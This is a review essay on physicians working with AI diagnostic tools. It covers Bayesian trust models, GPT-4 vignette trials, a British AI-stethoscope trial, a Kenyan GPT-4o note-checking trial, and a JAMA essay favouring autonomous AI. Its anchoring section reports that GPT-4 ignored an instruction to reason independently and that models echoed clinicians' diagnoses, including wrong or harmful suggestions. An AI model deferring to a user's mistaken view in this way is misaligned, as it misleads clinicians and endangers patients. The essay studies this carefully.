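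The Danish adopters pose a similar problem even with only one result. If training raised all their weights by 30%, they would treat negative AI predictions correctly, but their weight on positive ones would rise from 1.26 to about 1.64. A positive prediction would then raise their estimate from 50% to 76%, instead of the correct 67%. They need to learn that positive and negative predictions differ in strength, which a general message about trust doesn't teach.

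Two theoretical papers by overlapping teams work out when such errors matter most. In Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, the benefit of AI advice is the value of what it adds to a person's existing knowledge, minus the loss from combining the advice with that knowledge badly. If the loss exceeds the added value, informative advice makes decisions worse. That can't happen on average to someone who follows Bayes' rule with correct beliefs, because they can always give the advice no weight.

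Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, add a number for how much of the warranted weight a person gives to the AI. They call this trust, although it describes behaviour and not an attitude. They also define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For people who neglect the overlap completely, a more capable AI can reduce accuracy if:

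Overlap > 1 − trust ÷ 2

Someone who gives the AI full weight is at risk once more than half of its evidence overlaps with their own, while someone who gives it 0.285 of the warranted weight is at risk only when the overlap exceeds about 86%. But low trust also wastes any information the AI has that the person lacks.

The team estimated the 0.285 figure from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 points, even though they gave it little weight. In a simulation, raising trust to the best level added about 2.6 points for people using GPT-4o and almost nothing for those using Llama. Trusting the AI more can therefore be good advice when it is strong and provides mostly new evidence, but it is worse advice for radiologists whose AI analyzes the same image they do.

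### What a hypothetical tool leaves untested

Huang and colleagues argue that any distortion from using imaginary cases should affect both groups equally and so cancel out. This is only partly convincing, because physicians know dipstick tests well but have not used a tool like the hypothetical AI. They may have doubted that a real tool would perform as described, even though the researchers asked them to assume it had approval. One physician wrote, "I don't trust its validity". Someone who doubts a stated accuracy has a good reason to change their estimate less than Bayes' rule requires.

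Some evidence suggests that the physicians' answers reflect real practice. The quarter who prescribed most in the vignettes, before seeing any test result, worked in clinics that also prescribed more antibiotics for urinary infections to women of similar age. This makes the prescribing answers more credible, but it doesn't show how the physicians would treat an AI tool in their own clinics.

In the survey, the prediction appeared automatically, so physicians never had to decide whether to open the tool during a busy consultation. They also couldn't question it, because it gave only a positive or negative result. A language model that gives reasons might persuade some non-adopters, or it might lead physicians to treat reasons drawn from facts they already have as new evidence.

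Physicians also could not learn from experience, because they never found out who had an infection. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in which radiologists reading lung scans received feedback over time. The radiologists became more productive and rejected the AI's information less often, but did not stop rejecting it.

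## A second trial that changed how physicians and GPT-4 worked together

Physicians in the 2023 diagnosis trial gained little from GPT-4, perhaps because many asked it narrow questions or dismissed its answers. Some of the same researchers then gave physicians a set procedure for working with it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same six vignettes and 19-point rubric. Physicians who followed the procedure averaged 85% when GPT-4 analysed the case first and 82% when they analysed it first. Physicians using only conventional resources averaged 75%. This is good evidence that physicians can benefit from GPT-4's advice on such cases, but much weaker evidence that the procedure caused the benefit.

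### Two opinions and a synthesis

The 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, took part remotely between December 2024 and January 2025. Each had an hour for up to six cases. They used a custom version of GPT-4, which the researchers had adapted only by writing a long set of standing instructions. These set out three steps:

1. The physician and GPT-4 each analyse the case separately. GPT-4 lists five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. Physicians had to give only three of each, and the researchers wanted the longer lists to broaden their thinking.
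2. GPT-4 combines the two analyses in a table. For each diagnosis, the table shows whether it came from the physician, GPT-4 or both, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it.
3. The physician can discuss any of this with GPT-4 before submitting final answers.

One physician used the discussion to correct a mistake by GPT-4, which had written that a patient had a fever. The vignette said only that the patient felt feverish and had a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C). When the physician pointed this out, GPT-4 withdrew the claim.

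The researchers randomly assigned physicians to two groups. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the vignette and read GPT-4's analysis before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with the help of resources such as UpToDate or Google. They then pasted in the vignette and their answers, read GPT-4's analysis and the table, and chose whether to revise. The table was optional for the AI-first group. A facilitator showed everyone how to paste in a case, and the researchers reminded them that GPT-4 could be wrong.

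### Scores close to GPT-4's own

| | Conventional resources | AI second | AI first | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases graded | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Adjusted gain over conventional resources, in points (95% interval) | – | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) | 9.9 (4.7 to 15.0) | – |

The paper's abstract reports a median score of 90% for GPT-4 but average scores for the physicians. GPT-4's average was 87%, and neither group of physicians differed significantly from it. The trial again showed no sign of complementarity.

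The score for GPT-4 alone is more informative here than in the earlier trial because it measures the advice that physicians received. Everett and colleagues graded 30 of the analyses that GPT-4 had given to physicians in the AI-first group. The analyses scored about 87% and the physicians in that group scored 85%, so on average they did nearly as well as the advice they received.

The two orders produced similar overall scores. The AI-first group scored 3 percentage points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.6), in a trial designed to detect a difference of 10. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which were worth 4 of the 19 points, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

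### Cases that improved and cases that got worse

Physicians in the AI-second group recorded their answers before seeing GPT-4's, so the researchers could see what changed. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases analysed.) The net gain was 89 rubric points, or about 0.6 per case, out of a total gain of about 1.3 per case. Nearly half of the improvement came from the decisions that would most directly affect a patient, rather than from writing down more evidence.

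In eight cases the score rose from 0 to 4, meaning the physician began with the wrong diagnosis and no useful next step and ended with the best answer to both. In five more, it rose by 3 points. Next steps were worth at most 2 points, so the final diagnosis must have improved in those cases too. The other 39 gains were 1 or 2 points and could have come from adding a useful test. Eleven of the 12 losses were 1 point.

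These physicians were clearly willing to revise their answers. Before seeing GPT-4's analysis, they had perfect scores on this part of the rubric in 61 cases, which left about 85 with room for improvement. Scores rose in 52 of those. One would look for physicians who ignored good advice entirely in the remaining 33 or so, and for overreliance in the 12 cases where scores fell.

But we can't tell from the counts how often either error happened, because the researchers did not report whether GPT-4's advice was right in each case. A physician who kept an imperfect answer may have dismissed a better one from GPT-4, which would be underuse, or sensibly refused a worse one, or GPT-4 may have made the same mistake. Even some cases that improved could involve underuse, if the physician accepted a recommended test but rejected a correct diagnosis.

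Losses are ambiguous too. Chanda and colleagues, who did record whether each piece of advice was right, found that physicians replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 23 times. The assistant's advice was wrong in 17 of these cases. In the other six, the advice had just confirmed the physician's correct answer, so the physician was not following bad advice. If Everett's trial had a similar mix, some of its 12 losses would not be overreliance either.

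Physicians might also have improved some answers just by looking at them again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own design, but in their data a second look alone seems to have achieved little. The assistant was right in all 110 cases where physicians corrected an error. In the 44 cases where the physician and the assistant were both wrong at first, the physician never reached the right answer. This is an imperfect test because those questions were probably harder and wrong advice may have discouraged physicians from reconsidering.

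### Whether physicians should see the AI's opinion first

Anchoring means staying too close to the first opinion one sees. Everett and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's advice is more persuasive when physicians read it before forming their own view. The AI-first group's higher scores on diagnosis and next steps fit this explanation, because GPT-4's advice was usually good and physicians who stayed close to it would usually do well. Anchoring would make physicians' answers worse when the advice was bad, but Everett and colleagues did not report those cases separately.

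An earlier experiment found both the benefit and the drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the chest. Eleven saw an AI's estimates alongside each X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own judgements. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its estimates from the start marked it as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

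The researchers also looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, where it is easier to say who is right. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its estimates from the start were correct 96% of the time, and those who judged first were correct 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The experiment had few participants and the differences are small, but they suggest that seeing the AI's estimates first makes people more likely to accept both its good and bad advice.

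The drawback of judging first was that the radiologists then hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. The physicians in Everett's AI-second group revised their answers much more readily. GPT-4 gave them reasons and a critique of their own analysis, while the radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score. The tasks and professions also differed, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered.

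The evidence therefore doesn't favour one order in general. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared AI input during physicians' reasoning with input afterwards, and found that both substantially improved accuracy over unaided work. Researchers have also tried having people judge heart sounds before seeing the AI's advice. The better order probably depends on how good the advice is. Anchoring on an AI that is seldom wrong does little harm, but a physician's independent first judgement becomes more valuable the more often the AI is wrong.

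### When the AI repeats the physician's diagnosis

Asking physicians to judge first keeps their opinion independent of the AI's, but their answers may then influence the AI. In the AI-second group, GPT-4 received the physician's answers together with the vignette and instructions to finish its own analysis before considering those answers. The facilitator noticed signs in the transcripts that GPT-4 was not doing so, and the researchers decided to check.

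They sampled 29 cases from each group, matched so that both samples covered the same two vignettes, and compared GPT-4's lists in both samples with the AI-second physicians' answers. When GPT-4 had seen those answers, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it covers only two vignettes. Still, the difference for diagnoses, 14 cases against 1, is very unlikely to be due to chance. This difference doesn't show that GPT-4's advice got worse, because the diagnoses it repeated may have been right, and its five-place list still had room for two others after the physician's three.

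The repetition does reduce the value of agreement. In an invented example, a physician thinks a diagnosis is 50% likely to be right. An AI that has not seen the diagnosis names the same one 80% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If this AI agrees, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 89%. A second AI has seen the physician's diagnosis, and repeats it 95% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If this AI agrees, the probability rises only to 61%. Disagreement from the second AI is stronger evidence than disagreement from the first, since it should lower the probability to 11% rather than 18%.

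A physician who treats both kinds of agreement alike will be too confident after hearing from the second AI. This is a form of correlation neglect, the error Danish physicians made when they counted a dipstick result twice. In Everett's trial, 97% of the AI-second group said seeing GPT-4's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Much of that increase may have been justified, but some probably came from reading their own opinions repeated in GPT-4's response.

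Telling GPT-4 to ignore the physician's answers was an unreliable safeguard, because the answers were still in its prompt. It would be more reliable for the software to send GPT-4 the vignette alone, save its analysis, and only then add the physician's answers. The physician could still judge first, and the two opinions would be formed separately before the software compared them.

Later studies show that newer models have this weakness to varying degrees. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) first ran GPT-4o on data from the same trial. When it was given the clinician's diagnoses, the share of its lists that contained at least three of them rose from 8% to 79%. The team then tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When the models were given reasoning from a fictional clinician who had missed the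 correct diagnosis, the share of their lists that included the correct diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. The share fell by about 30 points for GPT-4o and hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

Good reasoning from a clinician had the opposite effect, raising the share of lists with the correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points on average. Some of this gain came from the AI copying the answer from the clinician's list. An AI that copies is least useful when a physician has missed the diagnosis and most needs a second opinion.

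A wrong diagnosis may also influence an AI more when it comes from a physician. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then gave them the same wrong diagnosis, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to medically untrained neighbours. Every model's final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 points lower when the diagnosis was attributed to clinicians. Because the wording of the two versions also differed in other ways, the researchers retested GPT-5-mini, changing only the description of the source. Its accuracy was 65% with advice from clinicians and 72% with advice from neighbours. People without medical authority can also sway models. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models switched to a patient's mistaken diagnosis in 23% of conversations.

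### Whether the workflow made the difference

Everett and colleagues attribute the physicians' gains to tailoring GPT-4 for collaboration rather than to a more capable model. In their preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, they had claimed only that the findings showed the potential of such tailoring. Their argument relies on a comparison with the earlier trial, in which physicians with ordinary ChatGPT gained only about 2 points. The two trials used the same vignettes and rubric. Physicians without AI scored about the same in both (74% and 75%), as did GPT-4 alone (medians of 92% and 89.5%).

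GPT-4 alone scored similarly in both trials, so a better model is unlikely to explain the larger gains in the second. But nobody randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary or the custom version, and the trials differed in other ways. Chance could also explain some of the contrast. The earlier trial's interval ran from −4 to 8 points, which includes the AI-second group's gain of 6.8. Allowing for the uncertainty in both trials, that gain could easily differ from the earlier one by chance, and the evidence that the AI-first group's gain of 9.9 was larger is only borderline.

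Another weakness is that no separate group of physicians worked without AI, so the 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers. Their gain therefore includes any benefit from a second attempt. They also knew a second attempt was coming and had to fit both into the hour, so they may have put less effort into the first. The baseline is close to the earlier trial's 74%, which suggests that this did not lower it much.

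The AI-first group provides better evidence that GPT-4 helped, because those physicians had no earlier answers to revise and were compared with other physicians in the same trial. But the researchers randomised sessions of up to five people rather than individuals, so the result is somewhat less certain than the number of physicians suggests. The trial's registration, Stanford University's *Diagnostic Reasoning With Customized GPT-4 Model*, names the comparison between the two AI groups as the main outcome and lists no comparison with conventional resources.

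Physicians had also become more used to chatbots. About a third of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. Practice may help people write better questions and judge when to believe the answers, whatever version of GPT-4 they use.

The most important change may have been that physicians now had to paste in the whole case, which many in the earlier trial had not done. Pasting is part of the new workflow, so the benefit could still come from the workflow in a broad sense. But a hospital could get that benefit without any synthesis or critique, by showing physicians how to paste in a case or having its software do it for them. Siden and colleagues found that pasting in whole cases was not linked to better scores, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

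The more elaborate steps may not have been essential. The synthesis was optional for the AI-first group, which did at least as well as the group that saw it automatically. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians never discussed a case with GPT-4, yet all 14 changed something after reading its analysis. In the management trial, physicians using GPT-4 without a custom workflow scored about as well as GPT-4 alone.

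To find out what the synthesis and critique add, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to the custom version or to ordinary GPT-4, with everyone pasting in the full case. A third group could answer twice using only conventional resources, which would measure the benefit of a second look. If the researchers also recorded whether GPT-4's advice was right in each case, they could count overreliance and underuse directly.

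## AI tools in working clinics in Britain and Kenya

Physicians in the experiments had time set aside for each case and an AI or its advice within easy reach. Two large trials tested AI in busy practices, where clinicians have patients waiting and can leave a new tool unused. British general practices that received an AI stethoscope diagnosed no more heart failure than practices that didn't, and after a year most of the practices that had it used it rarely or not at all. In Kenyan clinics, a language model that automatically checked clinicians' notes led to better records and treatment plans but had no clear effect on patients' health over the next two weeks.

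### An AI stethoscope for general practitioners

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stethoscope would help general practitioners (GPs) find heart disease earlier. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) explain the need for earlier detection in the trial's protocol, which has the same main title. British doctors make 70% to 80% of new heart failure diagnoses only after an emergency hospital admission, although most of these patients have already seen a GP.

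The clinician holds the stethoscope against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no predictions for a weakly pumping heart (the most common form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation and heart valve disease.

The researchers randomly chose 96 practices, with about 702,000 registered patients, to receive the stethoscopes and training. Another 109 practices, with about 851,000 patients, carried on as usual. Over 12 months, 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the stethoscopes.

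### Results for whole practices and for examined patients

Practices with AI stethoscopes diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either. This comparison includes every registered patient, though the vast majority were never examined with the device. It shows what a health service can expect if it hands out the stethoscopes and trains people to use them.

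A second comparison covers only patients whom clinicians examined with the device. *Waiting for the details* (2026), a StatsChat post by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, reports that these patients were 2.33 times as likely as similar patients in the other practices to receive a new diagnosis of heart failure (interval 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely for valve disease. British news outlets reported this success in August 2025, after a conference presentation. The result for whole practices came out months later, with the full paper.

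The second comparison is meant to show how using the device affects patients. But clinicians chose whom to examine with it, so randomisation no longer protects the comparison from bias. Suppose a GP sees two breathless patients with the same age and medical history. One also looks unwell and has swollen ankles, so the GP uses the AI stethoscope on that patient and also orders a blood test for heart failure. The blood test could reveal the disease even if the stethoscope contributed nothing.

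The researchers matched examined patients with similar ones from the control practices, but they could match only on what the records contained, and GPs often don't write down their suspicions. The control patients had seen a clinician in person at least once, though not necessarily one who listened to their heart. The researchers also lacked the data to include about half of the examined patients.

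A rough calculation suggests that 2.33 is too high. At most 1.8% of the patients in the 96 practices were examined with the device. If their usual rate of heart failure diagnosis was average, multiplying that rate by 2.33 would raise the practices' total by only about 2.4%, which the trial was too small to detect. But clinicians mostly used the device on people with symptoms, whose usual rate is surely higher. If their rate was four times the average, the total should have risen by nearly 10%, but the top of the interval for whole practices is a 2% rise. A ratio of 1.28, the bottom of the interval around 2.33, would fit much better.

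### Why practices stopped using it

After 12 months, 70% of the practices with the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that nearly 40% had stopped altogether and that five practices made 34% of the recordings. The average clinician used the device about 13 times in the year.

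*AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf's article for Imperial College London, where the trial team is based, attributes the lack of extra diagnoses mainly to inconsistent use. That can't be the whole explanation, because the total number of examinations was well above what the researchers had planned for. In the protocol, they expected each practice to examine at least 60 patients a year and hoped to detect a 22% rise in diagnoses. Practices averaged about 133 examinations, and on Pillay's figures about 92 without the five heaviest users, though many must have fallen short of 60.

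Clinicians said the device added steps to their work and didn't connect to their electronic records. To use it, they had to install an app on their own phones, pair the phone with the stethoscope and have a data connection. Pillay reports that they also had to enter results by hand and sometimes struggled to get a clean signal. When the researchers asked what would help most, clinicians ranked a link to the record system above being paid to use the device. The protocol had listed such a link only as something to consider if use was low.

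### Disbelieving a tool and not reaching for it

Two GPs might each see a patient with early heart failure. The first gets a positive result from the AI stethoscope but dismisses it, because the GP doesn't believe an algorithm can detect heart failure. The second thinks the device is excellent, but the phone has lost its connection and the clinic is running late, so the GP uses an ordinary stethoscope and hears nothing unusual. Both miss the disease and underuse the AI, but only the first is wrong about what the device can do.

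Evidence of the device's accuracy might change that GP's mind, but it wouldn't help the colleague who already trusts the device and needs one that takes less effort to use. The colleague may even be right not to use it. If the device adds two minutes to each examination and a GP uses it on 15 patients a day, the GP has half an hour less for other patients.

The reasons clinicians gave suggest that most non-use in Britain was of this practical kind. (The Danish physicians who ignored an AI prediction had it on the screen, so inconvenience can't explain what they did.) But the two reasons are hard to separate completely, because how much trouble people will take to use a tool depends on how useful they think it is. Digital Health reports that two-thirds of the patients the stethoscope flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it. A GP who remembers those false alarms might decide the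 device isn't worth the trouble. That would underrate it, because a one-in-three chance of heart failure is ample reason for a blood test.

Skipping the device also harms a patient only if it would have found disease that the GP missed. Hinze describes a separate study of 357 older patients in which an AI stethoscope detected valve disease in 12 of 13 affected patients, compared with 6 of 13 for an ordinary stethoscope. The AI stethoscope also gave false alarms for about 13% of the healthy patients, compared with about 4% for the ordinary one. However, the study had only 13 affected patients, and trained study staff operated the device instead of GPs.

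Pillay contrasts the British trial with EAGLE, an American trial of an AI that checks electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. The AI's result appeared in the electrocardiogram report, and an alert in the patient's record recommended a heart scan. Nearly all clinicians used the AI, and detection rose. Convenience was not the only difference between the trials, but the contrast supports what the British clinicians said about their record systems.

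### An AI that checks notes as clinicians write them

The tool in the Kenyan trial was also part of the record system. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most patients there and often have no senior colleague to consult.

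The tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o. As the officer fills in the record, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o without the patient's name and shows a coloured signal. Green means GPT-4o found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. The officer gets this advice without asking and can ignore it.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow alert advising her to check his heart, because the heart rate in the notes was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

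*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) found that clinicians used an earlier version of the tool in 46.8% of consultations over three months in 2024. By that September, use ranged from 40.7% at one clinic to 80.6% at another. Penda Health and OpenAI then reported on about 40,000 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). UCSF's *Editor's Pick* summarises the results as 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

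In the 2025 trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They analysed the results of 9,347 patients.

### How clinical officers responded to red alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated GPT-4o's advice, recorded whether the officer had followed it, and judged whether the officer's response was justified.

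| Experts' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Officers ignored 22% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they fully followed about a fifth of each. These percentages are rough because there were only 42 pieces of bad advice.

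The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. In 701 of those, the officer had ignored the advice or followed only part of it. Underuse was far more common than overreliance by the experts' judgement, partly because good advice was about 20 times as common as bad advice.

These counts are still weaker evidence of underuse than they seem. The experts read the notes, but the officer had met the patient and might have known, for example, that the family couldn't afford another test. Advice can also be safe and appropriate but unnecessary, in which case an officer loses nothing by skipping it. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations are helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

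The counts also don't include officers' reasons. Algorithm aversion may be one, but Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff about the earlier version for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, and the staff seem to have liked it. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the staff saw it as an aid that made them more thorough and left decisions to them. Officers in these clinics may see five or six patients an hour, so some may have acted on only the most urgent part of an alert.

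### Better records without clearly better health

The experts also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. All three gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

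The raw figures slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted ones favour the tool. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics, which may explain the difference. One clinic had 401 patients in the group without AI and 1,088 in the group with it, and another had 585 and 90. If patients in the AI group more often attended clinics where treatment tends to fail, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool. A benefit that appears only after adjustment and could be due to chance is still weak evidence that patients did better.

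The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure.

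Another possibility is that the records improved more than the care. Officers could copy GPT-4o's suggestions into the notes, which would improve the written plan even if the patient's care stayed the same. More specific measures of care give this some support. The tool made no clear difference to whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, or to how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, though, and an unplanned analysis found that antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run GPT-4o.

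### Real patients have no answer key

The British trial showed how many clinicians stop opening a tool once the novelty wears off, which most experiments on AI advice can't measure. The Kenyan trial followed patients after they went home, whereas a vignette study ends with the physician's answer. But researchers in a clinic often don't know the right diagnosis, as they usually do with a vignette.

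The British trial's main measure was the number of new diagnoses, which is a poor guide to accuracy. A StatsChat reader points out that a device that flagged patients at random could also increase diagnoses, because it would lead to more tests, some of which would find disease. Lumley agrees that the trial should probably have made diagnostic accuracy its main outcome. If the GP didn't suspect heart failure and the device didn't flag it, the patient would usually not have had a heart scan, so nobody knows how many cases both missed.

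The Kenyan researchers used expert opinion in place of a known answer. Their tool responded to what the officer had already written, so they also had something close to a record of the officer's first answer. If the experts had judged those original entries as well as the tool's advice, the researchers could have estimated the rates of underuse and overreliance.

The safety ratings cover only red alerts, so they don't show how often GPT-4o gave a green light to a mistake. The tool works only from the officer's notes, which could mislead it into approving one. When Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fictional clinician's harmful suggestions for next steps, it repeated between 78% and 90% of them, depending on how severe the harm would be. AI Consult is instructed to look for problems, which may make it less likely to repeat such suggestions. But an officer who reads a green light as confirmation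 could be relying on the tool too much, and the trial didn't measure this.

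## The 2026 proposal that AI should decide without a physician

Clinical officers in Kenya could ignore AI Consult's alerts, and physicians in the diagnosis trials could ignore GPT-4. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that this freedom may soon harm patients. They claim that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who can overrule it is likely to make care worse. Their argument is strong for tasks on which the AI is seldom wrong, but weaker for the kinds of case it handles badly. Most of their evidence comes from simulated patients.

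### Five tasks and four authors

The essay covers five tasks that depend on thinking and not on physical skill:

- getting relevant information from the patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases.

Emanuel and colleagues argue that generative AI already equals or outperforms licensed physicians at all five. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect it to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

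Two of the four have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI. Emanuel, a bioethicist, and Baker-Butler, a research fellow, work at the University of Pennsylvania. When people complained about these interests, the physician Vinay Prasad replied that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if he is right, the interests are a reason to check which studies the four relied on and which they set aside.

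Emanuel and colleagues dismissed Takita and colleagues' meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. According to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, the meta-analysis found that AI models were right 52.1% of the time, about as often as non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points less often than experts. The age of the models is a reasonable ground for ignoring these results when judging what AI can do now, because an old model's failures are weak evidence about its successors. Its successes are more informative, since they suggest that later models will do at least as well.

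### Evidence that people make a better AI worse

For its claim about overruling, the proposal relies most on a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT. The team collected experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. MIT Sloan reports that they pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. An effect size puts the difference between two conditions on a common scale, so that researchers can average results from different tasks. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

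Combining people with AI improved on people's performance when they were better than the AI alone, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations often fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative work. At least 20 of the experiments were medical.

A likely reason is that judging advice takes much the same skill as doing the task. Clark (2024) describes this as "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors" in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*. Someone who can't spot a fake review unaided will struggle to tell which of the AI's judgments to reject.

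People might do better if they could learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most gave participants few opportunities to learn, such as feedback on whether they were right. People and AI together did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback. When participants also received explanations of the AI's advice, the pair tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, but with explanations and no feedback, it tended to do worse. Because these comparisons are between studies, other differences among the studies might explain the pattern.

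The essay's other main source on teams is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Peng Liu and colleagues. In the abstract, which Fitton (2025) shared on a health forum, they report that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that a clinician and an AI together rarely outperform the better of the two working alone. Less experienced clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they judged the case first. The essay quotes the review's finding that teams did not outperform AI alone. But the teams may still have equalled the AI, so the finding is better evidence that physicians add nothing than that they do harm.

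Trials disagree on whether AI alone does better than physicians using it. In a study by McDuff and colleagues, listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, 20 physicians suggested up to ten diagnoses for difficult published cases. Their lists included the right diagnosis 44.4% of the time without AI and 51.7% with it, while the AI alone included it 59.1% of the time. GPT-4 alone also did much better than physicians using it in the 2023 diagnosis trial, but the two did about equally well in the management trial and in Everett's trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI, but the interval was wide enough to include a large difference in either direction.

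### Recent results for AI working alone

The essay's premise is that AI alone is better than physicians alone, and recent tests give this a good deal of support.

| Test | Physicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or close diagnosis of 76 emergency patients at triage | 50.0% and 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Management reasoning on written cases | 34% | 89% |
| Diagnosis of difficult published cases, choosing questions and tests | 20% | 80% to 85.5% |
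| Main diagnosis in 150 invented primary care consultations | 57% | 67% to 82% |

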